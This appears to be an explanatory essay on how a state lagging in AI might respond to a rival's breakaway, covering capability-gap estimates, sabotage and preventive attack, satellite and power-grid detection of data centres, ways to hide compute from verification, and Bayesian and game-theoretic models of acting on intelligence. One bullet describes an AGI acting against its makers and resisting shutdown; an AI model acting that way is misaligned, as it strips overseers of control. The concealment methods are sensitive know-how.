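# How states respond when a rival pulls ahead quickly in AI

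## AI capability gaps and the choices of a state that is behind

An AI capability gap is the difference between what two states' best artificial intelligence systems can do. Analysts usually measure it as the number of months the state behind would need to reach the leader's present level. A gap in chatbots or office software mostly matters to the firms that sell them. A gap starts to affect the risk of war when a government believes that a rival's lead is about to grow quickly and bring military or economic power with it.

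Suppose an intelligence service reports that a rival's largest AI laboratory has handed most of its research to its own AI systems. According to one source inside the laboratory, each new model now takes half as long to build as the last. Ministers cannot check the report. If they act and the source is wrong, they will have started a crisis over nothing, but if the source is right and they wait a year, they may have no useful options left. In most writing on this decision, the United States leads and China is behind, but the reasoning applies to any two rival states.

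### The worry and its vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Most contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American policy research organisation RAND, also expect such a system to work with some autonomy. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, applies the word to AI that performs thousands of functions as well as people do and only some of them dramatically better. A minister told that a rival is "close to superintelligence" would want to know which meaning was intended.

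The ministers' report describes automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. While people do that work, a state that is behind can hire similar people, read the same papers and copy the results. Once AI systems do it, the leader's better model may also be better at AI research, so its lead could help it pull further ahead.

The best-known version of this worry is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over every rival and stay ahead. Bostrom argued that this depends on how long a project takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence and how far behind the next project is. If the transition takes days or weeks and the next project is months behind, the first project reaches superintelligence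 alone, but if it takes decades, several projects go through it together. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the transition takes some months. Whether any lead in AI could be decisive against a nuclear power is a separate and disputed question.

By 2025 the worry had reached the US Senate. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony that drew on a paper written with Joel Predd, a RAND colleague, asked senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Mitre and Predd's five problems are these:

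- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, by altering what wins wars and which states can make use of it.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act on its own, against its makers' intentions, and resist attempts to turn it off.
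- **Instability.** The race itself might bring on a conflict, whatever the technology turns out to do.

For a state that is behind, wonder weapons and systemic shifts call for opposite policies. If AGI's power comes from a single weapon, being even a few weeks late could be fatal. If it comes from adoption, a state that develops AGI second can still gain the military advantage by using it better. Mitre told senators that, in military history, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. Nonexperts empowered by AI and AI that escapes human control also threaten the leader, which gives rivals a shared reason to talk.

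The ministers in the scenario face instability, which can arise even if AGI does not exist. Mitre warned that a state's threshold for action would depend on what it perceives as well as on what its rival can do. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that even if a disarming first strike with AGI is a technical fantasy, fear that a rival will soon be able to launch one could move a government to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly trace the race itself to the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

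The kind of attack Mueller has in mind would be preventive. A state attacks preventively when it expects the balance of power to shift against it, and preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb to use. Bombing a rival's data centres to stop a future superintelligence would also be preventive.

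### How large the gap is now

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, in data up to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. These estimates of the gap are less precise than they look. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored about 145, slightly below the 147 of OpenAI's o3, released that April. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153, wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December.

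Most 2026 estimates of the gap are smaller. The US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July it tested GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model released in mid-June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and that in cyber skills it matched an Anthropic model only four months older.

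Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat the newest American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which produces the parts of software that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the strongest American models at hacking, which a defence ministry has more reason to care about than web pages. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models got to between 28 and 29. The strongest American models also achieved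 the most severe outcome, running code of their choice on the target, on 20 of 41 exploit-writing tasks. Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

The newest figure, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is smaller again. Raschka counted the days that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months between open and closed models since January. Both are imperfect measures of the gap between the United States and China because some open models are American, such as Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on Raschka's count. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of about 3 percent, but a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. For released models,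 general benchmarks at the end of 2026 suggest a gap of three to four months, with a wider gap in cyberattack capability.

China's lag behind the United States in AI may grow. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. American laboratories have also become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people who spoke to The Business Times, reports that Z.ai's next flagship model is late, partly because distillation has become harder, and that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models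 may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

The gap between two countries is usually measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Governments want to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the measured lag is 93 days, catching up to that level will take 93 days only if the follower can repeat the leader's last three months of progress at the same speed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If China lost some of the American part, it would need longer to catch up, but the lag measured that day would be the same.

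A country's position in AI also depends on more than its best company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three firms at the American frontier and dozens of capable developers in China, several of which are strong in one field, as ByteDance is in video. If one or two of the Chinese developers fail, China keeps its position. Having so many developers also makes surprises more likely, and Gul notes that these surprises often catch experienced China watchers off guard.

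All of these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Laboratories finish models before they release them and may keep some back, so outsiders cannot compare the best systems each side has in house, which is the comparison that matters most. A measured gap of three months is really six if American laboratories hold a model for three months before release and Chinese ones publish at once, but it is still three if both hold their models for the same time. One forum comment from 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the American lead at under two months, but only by leaving out Anthropic's Mythos. This is a large omission, because Mythos Preview scored 57 on the exploit-writing benchmark that CAISI used, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. The commenter adds that the internal model is the one that counts in a race towards self-improving AI. The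 comment is a weak source for the size of the lead, but this point is sound, because a laboratory that automates its research will use the best model it has, whether or not it has released it.

### What a state behind can do

Mueller's RAND paper *Heeding the Risks* (2025) is the most direct treatment of the choices facing a state that is behind. It classifies strategic responses to a rival that seems about to win the race to AGI, and concentrates on preventive actions, meaning steps to undermine the rival's programme. Mueller uses past shifts in power and the spread of nuclear weapons to identify factors likely to sway leaders towards or against an attack. Uncertainty about AGI can make the pressure to act early especially strong, but it can also deter leaders from taking a great risk when they don't know how large or how near the danger is.

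With the peaceful options included, a state behind has seven broad responses.

| Response | What the state does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Lives with the gap and prepares for its effects | Confidence that the lead will not threaten its survival |
| Catch up | Builds, buys or copies its way to the leader's level | Chips, engineers and enough time |
| Depend on the leader | Uses the leader's systems | A leader that will supply them and keep supplying them |
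| Bargain | Offers something in return for limits or a share of the benefits | Something the leader wants, and a way to check compliance |
| Deter | Threatens to impose costs if the leader goes past a certain point | A threat the leader believes |
| Sabotage | Damages the leader's project, usually in secret | Access to its networks, suppliers or staff |
| Attack | Destroys the project by open force | Forces that can reach it, and a way to survive the reply |

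Most governments would combine several of these responses. Chinese laboratories that distil American models, for example, are catching up while depending on the leader, so an American crackdown can slow them. Other responses conflict, since a state caught sabotaging its rival will find bargaining harder. The responses also take different amounts of time. A cyberattack might take weeks to prepare if the attacker already has access, while building a domestic chip industry takes many years. A government that believes it has only months left therefore loses the slow, peaceful options first.

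Nuclear powers have the widest choice. China or Russia could try any of the seven options, and a state whose nuclear forces would survive a first strike can also accept a gap for longer than others can. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that even a leading state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This reassures a government only as long as it believes in its own deterrent. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising that deterrent.

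Advanced states without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, can threaten less than nuclear-armed states can, but they have more to trade. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI processors use. This gives their governments bargaining power if they are willing to withhold supplies. Most of these advanced states also rely on the United States for their defence, so sabotaging or attacking an American project would mean acting against the country that protects them. Their realistic choices are therefore to build what they can, to bargain, and to depend on the leader on the best terms they can get.

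Small states mostly have to accept the gap and depend on others, though they have some choice about whom. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 with open weights, which Axios noted would let governments adapt the model and run it on their own systems. A small state that does this relies on the runner-up instead of the leader, and gets a somewhat weaker model that no foreign company can switch off. Some small and middle-sized states also have land and electricity to offer. Malaysia hosts data centres full of American chips, some reportedly serving Chinese customers, so the November rule affects its economy even though it has no frontier laboratory.

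## What a state can observe of a rival's AI project

The ministers' warning came from one person inside the rival's laboratory. Before acting on it, their government would compare it with everything else its intelligence services can collect. Most of that evidence concerns buildings, energy and chips, which are fairly visible. Algorithms, internal models and how much of the research AI systems do are much harder to see.

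| Signal | What it reveals | When it arrives | How a state can hide or fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Size and construction stage of large data centres | Often a year or more before the chips run | Build underground, or split the project among small sites |
| Power supply | How much electricity a site uses, and sometimes for what | At once, for anyone with the meter readings | Generate power on site, or sit behind a factory's meter |
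| Chip purchases | An upper limit on computing power | Some months before the chips are in use | Smuggle, buy through front companies, or stockpile |
| Hiring and staff movements | Which skills a project needs, and who has gone quiet | Over months | Recruit through other employers |
| Published models and scores | What an earlier system could do | After release, which may be long after training | Keep the best model back |
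| Leaks | Plans, shortages and internal results | Unpredictably | Plant false documents |
| Spies and hacking | Internal models, methods and the degree of automation | Within days if access exists, otherwise after years | Tighten security, or feed a known spy false reports |

### Buildings, energy and chips

Large AI data centres give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually sits outside the building or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts at Epoch AI also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that they count the cooling units, measure the fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they work out how much power the computers can draw and how many chips that power would run. At one Google building in Omaha, they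 counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be accurate to within a factor of 1.4. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79 percent. An intelligence service with its own satellites would presumably find more. A small state without satellites can use Epoch AI's public data or buy commercial tracking. The Federation of American Scientists'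 *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes one such product, the data centre model sold by SemiAnalysis.

A state can see a rival's data centre under construction long before it starts running. At Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later, by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases the second date partly on coloured blurs left by spinning fans in a satellite image. For another building, the clues included cars parked out front. By August 2026 the campus had computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even an exact figure for a site's capacity would not reveal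 who rents the chips or what they run on them, which companies often keep secret.

Electricity readings could help show whether a site is training a model or serving one to customers, because the two draw power in different patterns. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, reports telling them apart using measurements from the grid upstream of a site's own meter. But a foreign government rarely has such readings and would probably have to hack the utility to get them. A site with its own power plant would not appear in the utility's data. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

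Chip sales limit how much computing power a rival can hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for a very large secret project if one owner held them all, but they are more likely to be scattered among many owners.

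### How well a project could hide

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At a tenth of that power, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A group of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin, because it comes from one image classifier, which found every site above the threshold in its sample and missed all four below it.

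That test also involved owners who were not trying to hide. If a state does conceal a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Mines and other underground sites would be much easier to maintain than undersea ones, and builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining. Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers' records might expose such a site, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. They accept that a hidden site with strong security could defeat this and most other methods.

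A state could also divide the work through distributed training, in which many small groups of chips each train a copy of the same model and periodically exchange updates. Parshall asked whether electricity data could expose a group of only 16 H100s. Including cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. In one sample of commercial buildings with loads of at least 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1 percent drew power that steadily.

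A Canadian utility has already used electricity data to search for small hidden sites. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and Parshall estimates that each site drew roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its grid with the readings on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. But BC Hydro was searching its own network, and a rival government has no such access unless a treaty provides for inspections. Dividing a project among small sites therefore remains a good way to hide it from foreigners.

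How long would the project need to stay hidden? Beyond a certain length, a training run is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Parshall calculates this limit as

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If a treaty had slowed these to 6, 50 and 3 percent, they would add up to about 0.49 as continuous rates, and the limit would be about two years. With the present rates that Parshall gives for hardware (1.37 times a year) and algorithms (three times), the formula yields less than nine months, even without any growth in spending.

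About 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 operations in two years. That is the ceiling in two of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The chips would draw 32 megawatts, enough to detect by satellite if they were all in one ordinary building. Finishing sooner would take more chips and more power.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that under a US-China agreement the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous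 evidence. The group admits to substantial uncertainty, and its members had different intuitions about secret projects. The estimates also depend on more cooperation than a government would get from a hostile rival.

### Inside the laboratory

Tests of released models do not cover what a laboratory has not released. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) pointed out that China could not try Anthropic's Mythos because it was not available, and would have to steal it to find out what it could do. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* raises the reverse possibility, that a Chinese model of similar strength stays inside laboratories and ministries and outsiders hear only rumours of it.

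Changes in where researchers work or whether they publish sometimes reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme. A foreign service might likewise notice leading AI researchers who stop publishing or leave for an employer they will not name. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor researchers' employment. However, monitoring employment would be a poor way to detect automated AI research, because a laboratory that hands its work to AI systems may need fewer new people, and outsiders could mistake the fall in hiring for a shortage of money.

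Leaks can be much more specific. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing resources and the quality of Huawei's hardware. Tech Buzz China checked the claims against technical papers and supply-chain data, which was sensible because executives exaggerate and governments can forge documents. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could automate its research without outsiders finding out. The obstacles it lists include foreign intelligence agencies and employees who talk, which becomes more likely when the breakthrough is bigger and more people know about it.

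A government would most likely need an insider or access to the laboratory's network to learn how much of the research is automated. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a major power might try to get this information. Hackers would attack the network, recruiters would approach staff at every level, and others would tamper with hardware before it reached the laboratory. Specialists would study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues to what the computers were doing. Such operations can take years, so an intelligence service that starts only when it hears of a breakthrough will probably be too late. The same access would let a state steal the model and use it to catch up.

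### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Most American companies had not yet publicly matched OpenAI's recent breakthrough in such models, according to *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. DeepSeek had spent far less money and used much less infrastructure than American laboratories did for frontier models, so an analyst who ranked companies by their chips would have placed it well behind. The release shook financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

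DeepSeek's developers attributed its success partly to better algorithms. Reports soon followed that OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had, less legitimately, distilled OpenAI's models. Satellite images and chip counts could not have revealed either. Restricting a rival's chips may make such surprises more likely. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told The Washington Times (2025) that engineers under export controls look for solutions that less constrained American laboratories may never need.

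Yet DeepSeek had made much of the warning public, releasing a preview of R1 in November 2024 and a detailed paper on the model it was built on in December. Analysts who read and tested what the company published would have been less surprised than those who counted its chips. R1 came several months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, so officials had underestimated how close a follower was, which is a smaller failure than missing a rival that has moved ahead.

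### Arnold's four observation problems

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold uses the R1 case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a critique of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM is the claim that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Such deterrence depends on each side detecting the other's bid, and Arnold sees four obstacles to this detection.

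The usual proxies for a rival's AI progress are poor. Chips, computing power and data centres are easiest to count, but new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. A state that relies on the visible proxies can overestimate or underestimate its rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a new model design that put China ahead.

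Rapid progress makes a rival's project harder to observe, since a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts understood what had happened. Monitoring is also harder when development is spread across many laboratories and sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and several more in allied European countries, many with more than one site. MAIM's proponents expect AI-assisted verification to help once development is less centralised, but Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

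Spying can also provoke a rival. An agent who can report on a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods too, and the laboratory's government cannot easily tell which the agent was sent to do. Each side therefore has good reason to increase secrecy and spread false information that understates its progress, which leaves the other side with even less reliable information.

Dispersal looks the least serious of the four problems at present. By Gul's count, only three American firms are at the frontier, and their largest training runs need enormous sites. Speed matters more if capabilities rise suddenly. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects that China would have time to notice progress that took months or years, and thinks a sudden jump would be surprising because the trend so far has been fairly steady. Poor proxies and provocative spying are harder to dismiss.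 Because the proxies are poor, a government has to spy, and the spying may alarm its rival.

### Open and closed targets

Delaney also answers Arnold's doubts more directly, arguing that American AI projects probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical progress, so China could learn much of what satellites cannot show. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built with existing supply chains could contain hidden Chinese devices for surveillance or sabotage. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes that report's finding that former insiders blame poor controls on a culture that put speed before security. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence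 services are far more capable.

The evidence for this reply is mostly about how vulnerable American laboratories are. It makes Chinese access likely, but it does not show how much Chinese intelligence services have learned or whether their reports reach the leadership in time. Arnold agrees that Western laboratories have been lax, though he sees some signs of improvement. If they tighten their security, China will know less about them, which some supporters of deterrence might regret. Delaney lists not pursuing the highest level of security, so that rivals can see more, as an option for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence.

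China is a harder target for human spies than the United States because its government faces fewer limits on watching its own citizens, and its leading AI companies have close ties to the state and must assist it on request. American developers file building and air-quality permits that local governments often put online, and some executives announce their plans on social media. Chinese companies are more open about their models, and many publish the weights, which lets American testers examine them closely.

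China could therefore assess an American lead more easily than the United States could assess a Chinese one. If China were ahead, the US government could still count the cooling towers at Horinger and test any models Chinese companies published. It would probably know much less about the models they didn't release, and if they stopped publishing, it would lose its best source of evidence about Chinese capabilities.

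## How a state that is behind interprets what it observes

The ministers now have an insider's report, satellite images of the rival's data centres and test results for its older models. They have to judge whether automated research is rapidly widening the rival's lead (a breakaway), whether a breakaway would bring decisive power, and what the rival would do with that power. Nearly all their evidence is about whether the project exists. Satellite images of cooling towers cannot show whether a future AI system could disarm a nuclear state, and even a perfect spy inside the laboratory would learn little about what the rival's leader will want two years later.

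### From evidence to a probability

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, sets out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In its simplest form,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the belief is false.

The numbers here are illustrative. Before any warning, the ministers think there is a 5 percent chance of a breakaway, or odds of 1 to 19. Analysts then estimate that 40 percent of real breakaways would produce a report like the insider's, and that 10 percent of ordinary projects would too, because people boast, misunderstand what they see or pass on planted stories. The report is therefore four times more likely if a breakaway is under way than if it isn't, which raises the odds to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17 percent.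 That is more than triple the ministers' original estimate, but the report is still probably wrong.

Another signal of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46 percent, provided it is independent of the insider. An intercepted order moving most of the laboratory's human researchers to other work might qualify. If an allied intelligence service reported the same story after talking to the same insider, the probability would stay at about 17 percent, however many services passed it on. Ministers often cannot tell whether reports share a source, because agencies hide their sources even from allies. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story German intelligence had passed to Washington.

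The starting estimate matters a great deal. After two independent signals, a minister who started at 1 percent reaches only 14 percent, while one who started at 20 percent reaches 80 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same reports. Their conclusions differ because they already disagreed about whether AI can automate its own improvement, and satellite images will not resolve that disagreement.

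The ministers could also mistake the probability of a breakaway for the probability of disaster. Suppose they see a 46 percent chance of a breakaway, a 30 percent chance that it would give the rival decisive power, and a 50 percent chance that the rival would use that power against them. The chance of all three together is about 7 percent. That is not the whole risk, because a smaller lead could still hurt them, but a briefing that gave only the 46 percent figure would badly mislead them.

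### False alarms and missed warnings

Whether 17 percent is enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the extra cost of acting when there is no breakaway, and M the extra cost of failing to act when there is one. With p as the probability of a breakaway, a government that wants the lowest expected cost should act when

p > F / (F + M).

| Evidence | Odds | Probability of a breakaway | Acting is worthwhile if a missed warning costs |
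|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 19 | 5% | More than 19 times as much as a false alarm |
| One report | 4 to 19 | 17% | More than 4.75 times as much |
| Two reports from one source | 4 to 19 | 17% | More than 4.75 times as much |
| Two independent signals | 16 to 19 | 46% | More than 1.2 times as much |

The more harm a response would do if the alarm were false, the more certain a government should be before choosing it. Assigning more analysts does little harm, so a 5 percent chance that the alarm is real may justify it. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that destroys the attacker, and a government that did so based on one report would run a roughly five in six risk of having acted on a false alarm.

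An intelligence service can disastrously misread a threat even when it is watching the right place. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, recounts that Israeli intelligence was already watching the two armies that attacked in October 1973 (NIPP, 2025). It saw them move but thought they were conducting an exercise. Israel had raised its alert that spring for an attack that never came, which made it harder to sound the alarm again. Similarly, if a state spends heavily to respond to each new American model, its leaders could stop listening to warnings by the time the United States actually starts to pull away.

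### A model of attack under imperfect intelligence

Bayes' rule does not account for how the rival decides whether to build, a decision that may depend on how well others can observe its project. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, analyse this decision as a game between two hostile states. One state secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb. If it does not build one, it can prove this by opening its facilities. If it keeps them closed, its enemy consults an intelligence system that is right with probability α, then decides whether to destroy the facilities. Both states know α.

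The enemy does not know how much opening up would harm the suspected state. Some governments would open up to avoid an attack, while others would rather be attacked. Jelnov and colleagues put Saddam Hussein in the second group. He thought that revealing he had no weapons of mass destruction would weaken him at home and encourage Iran and Israel to attack, and he expected his regime to survive a war.

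In their worked example, each state values the possible outcomes as follows, with 1 as the best and 0 as the worst.

| Outcome | Value to the suspected state | Value to its enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a bomb; enemy holds back | 1 | 0 |
| Builds a bomb; enemy attacks | 0 | 0.7 |
| Does not build; enemy holds back | 0.15 | 1 |
| Does not build; enemy attacks | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Does not build and opens its facilities | 0.15 minus the cost of opening | 1 |

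The enemy loses 0.8 if it attacks by mistake and 0.7 if it misses a bomb. Under the rule for acting on a warning, it should therefore attack when the probability of a bomb is above 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53 percent.

Suppose the intelligence system is right 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent of suspected states would lose too much by opening up. The other 10 percent open up and are safe. A state that will not open up builds a bomb 82 percent of the time, because it wants one badly and has a fair chance of going undetected. The enemy knows this, so a report of "no bomb" lowers its estimate of the probability of a bomb only from 82 to 53 percent, exactly its threshold for attacking. It always attacks after a report of "bomb", and it attacks 37.5 percent of the time after a report of "no bomb". If it never attacked after a report of "no bomb", a state that refused to open up would always build.

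The overall chance of an attack is 73 percent. In about one case in 20, the suspected state has no bomb, the intelligence system correctly reports that, and the enemy attacks anyway.

Better intelligence makes the enemy less aggressive. The change comes when α passes

(1 − r) / (1 − r + w),

where r and w are the values to the suspected state of not building and then suffering an attack (r) or escaping one (w). In the example this is about 86 percent. Above that level the enemy never attacks after a report of "no bomb", and it sometimes holds back even after a report of "bomb". With a system that is right 95 percent of the time, the same formulas give a 6 percent chance that the state builds and a 9 percent chance of an attack. Both sides do better, so Jelnov and colleagues conclude that the suspected state could gain by improving its enemy's intelligence, for example through leaks. These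 results hold for a state that wants the bomb enough to take large risks. If it fears an attack more than it regrets going without a bomb, the enemy is less aggressive at every level of accuracy.

A later paper by the same three economists, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (2018), allows for the possibility that a state without a bomb wants to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. In that version, attacks on states without a bomb still occur, even when the intelligence is correct.

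An AI race differs from this game in ways that could make an attack either less or more likely. A nuclear-armed leader could retaliate, which the model leaves out. That possibility makes acting on a false alarm far more dangerous and should discourage attack. But an AI laboratory has no accepted way to prove that it is not automating its research, whereas a state without a bomb can prove its innocence to inspectors. No one knows how accurate intelligence about AI is, either. The finding most likely to apply to AI is that a government with poor intelligence cannot relax after a reassuring report, because it expects its rival to exploit that weakness.

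### Two Soviet readings of the West

In 1942, Georgy Flyorov searched American journals for reactions to a discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak had made two years earlier, that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. He noticed that the journals were no longer publishing research on nuclear fission. A single neglected paper would have meant little, but scientists across a whole field rarely stop publishing just after an exciting discovery unless someone has asked them to.

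There were innocent explanations for the silence. Many physicists had moved to radar and other war work, and American scientists had begun to withhold fission papers in 1940, before their country had a large bomb project, to keep the results from Germany. The silence was good evidence that Americans took the possibility of a bomb seriously, but it gave little indication of how far they had got. Stalin's government also had independent evidence from Soviet agents in Britain, who had obtained the findings of the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists that judged a uranium bomb feasible.

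In September 1942 the Soviet leadership ordered uranium research to resume, but it kept the effort fairly small until the United States bombed Hiroshima. Officials could believe that the American project was real and still doubt that it would matter much, especially during a war for survival. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, reportedly suspected that some of the intelligence had been planted to waste Soviet resources.

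Forty years later the Soviet Union made the opposite mistake. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, launched Operation RYaN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Soviet intelligence officers abroad had to watch for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing to strike first, such as lights on late in government buildings, unusual movements by senior officials and blood drives. Moscow told its officers in London to track the price paid for blood, although British donors are not paid. Analysts also fed thousands of figures into a computer model that expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

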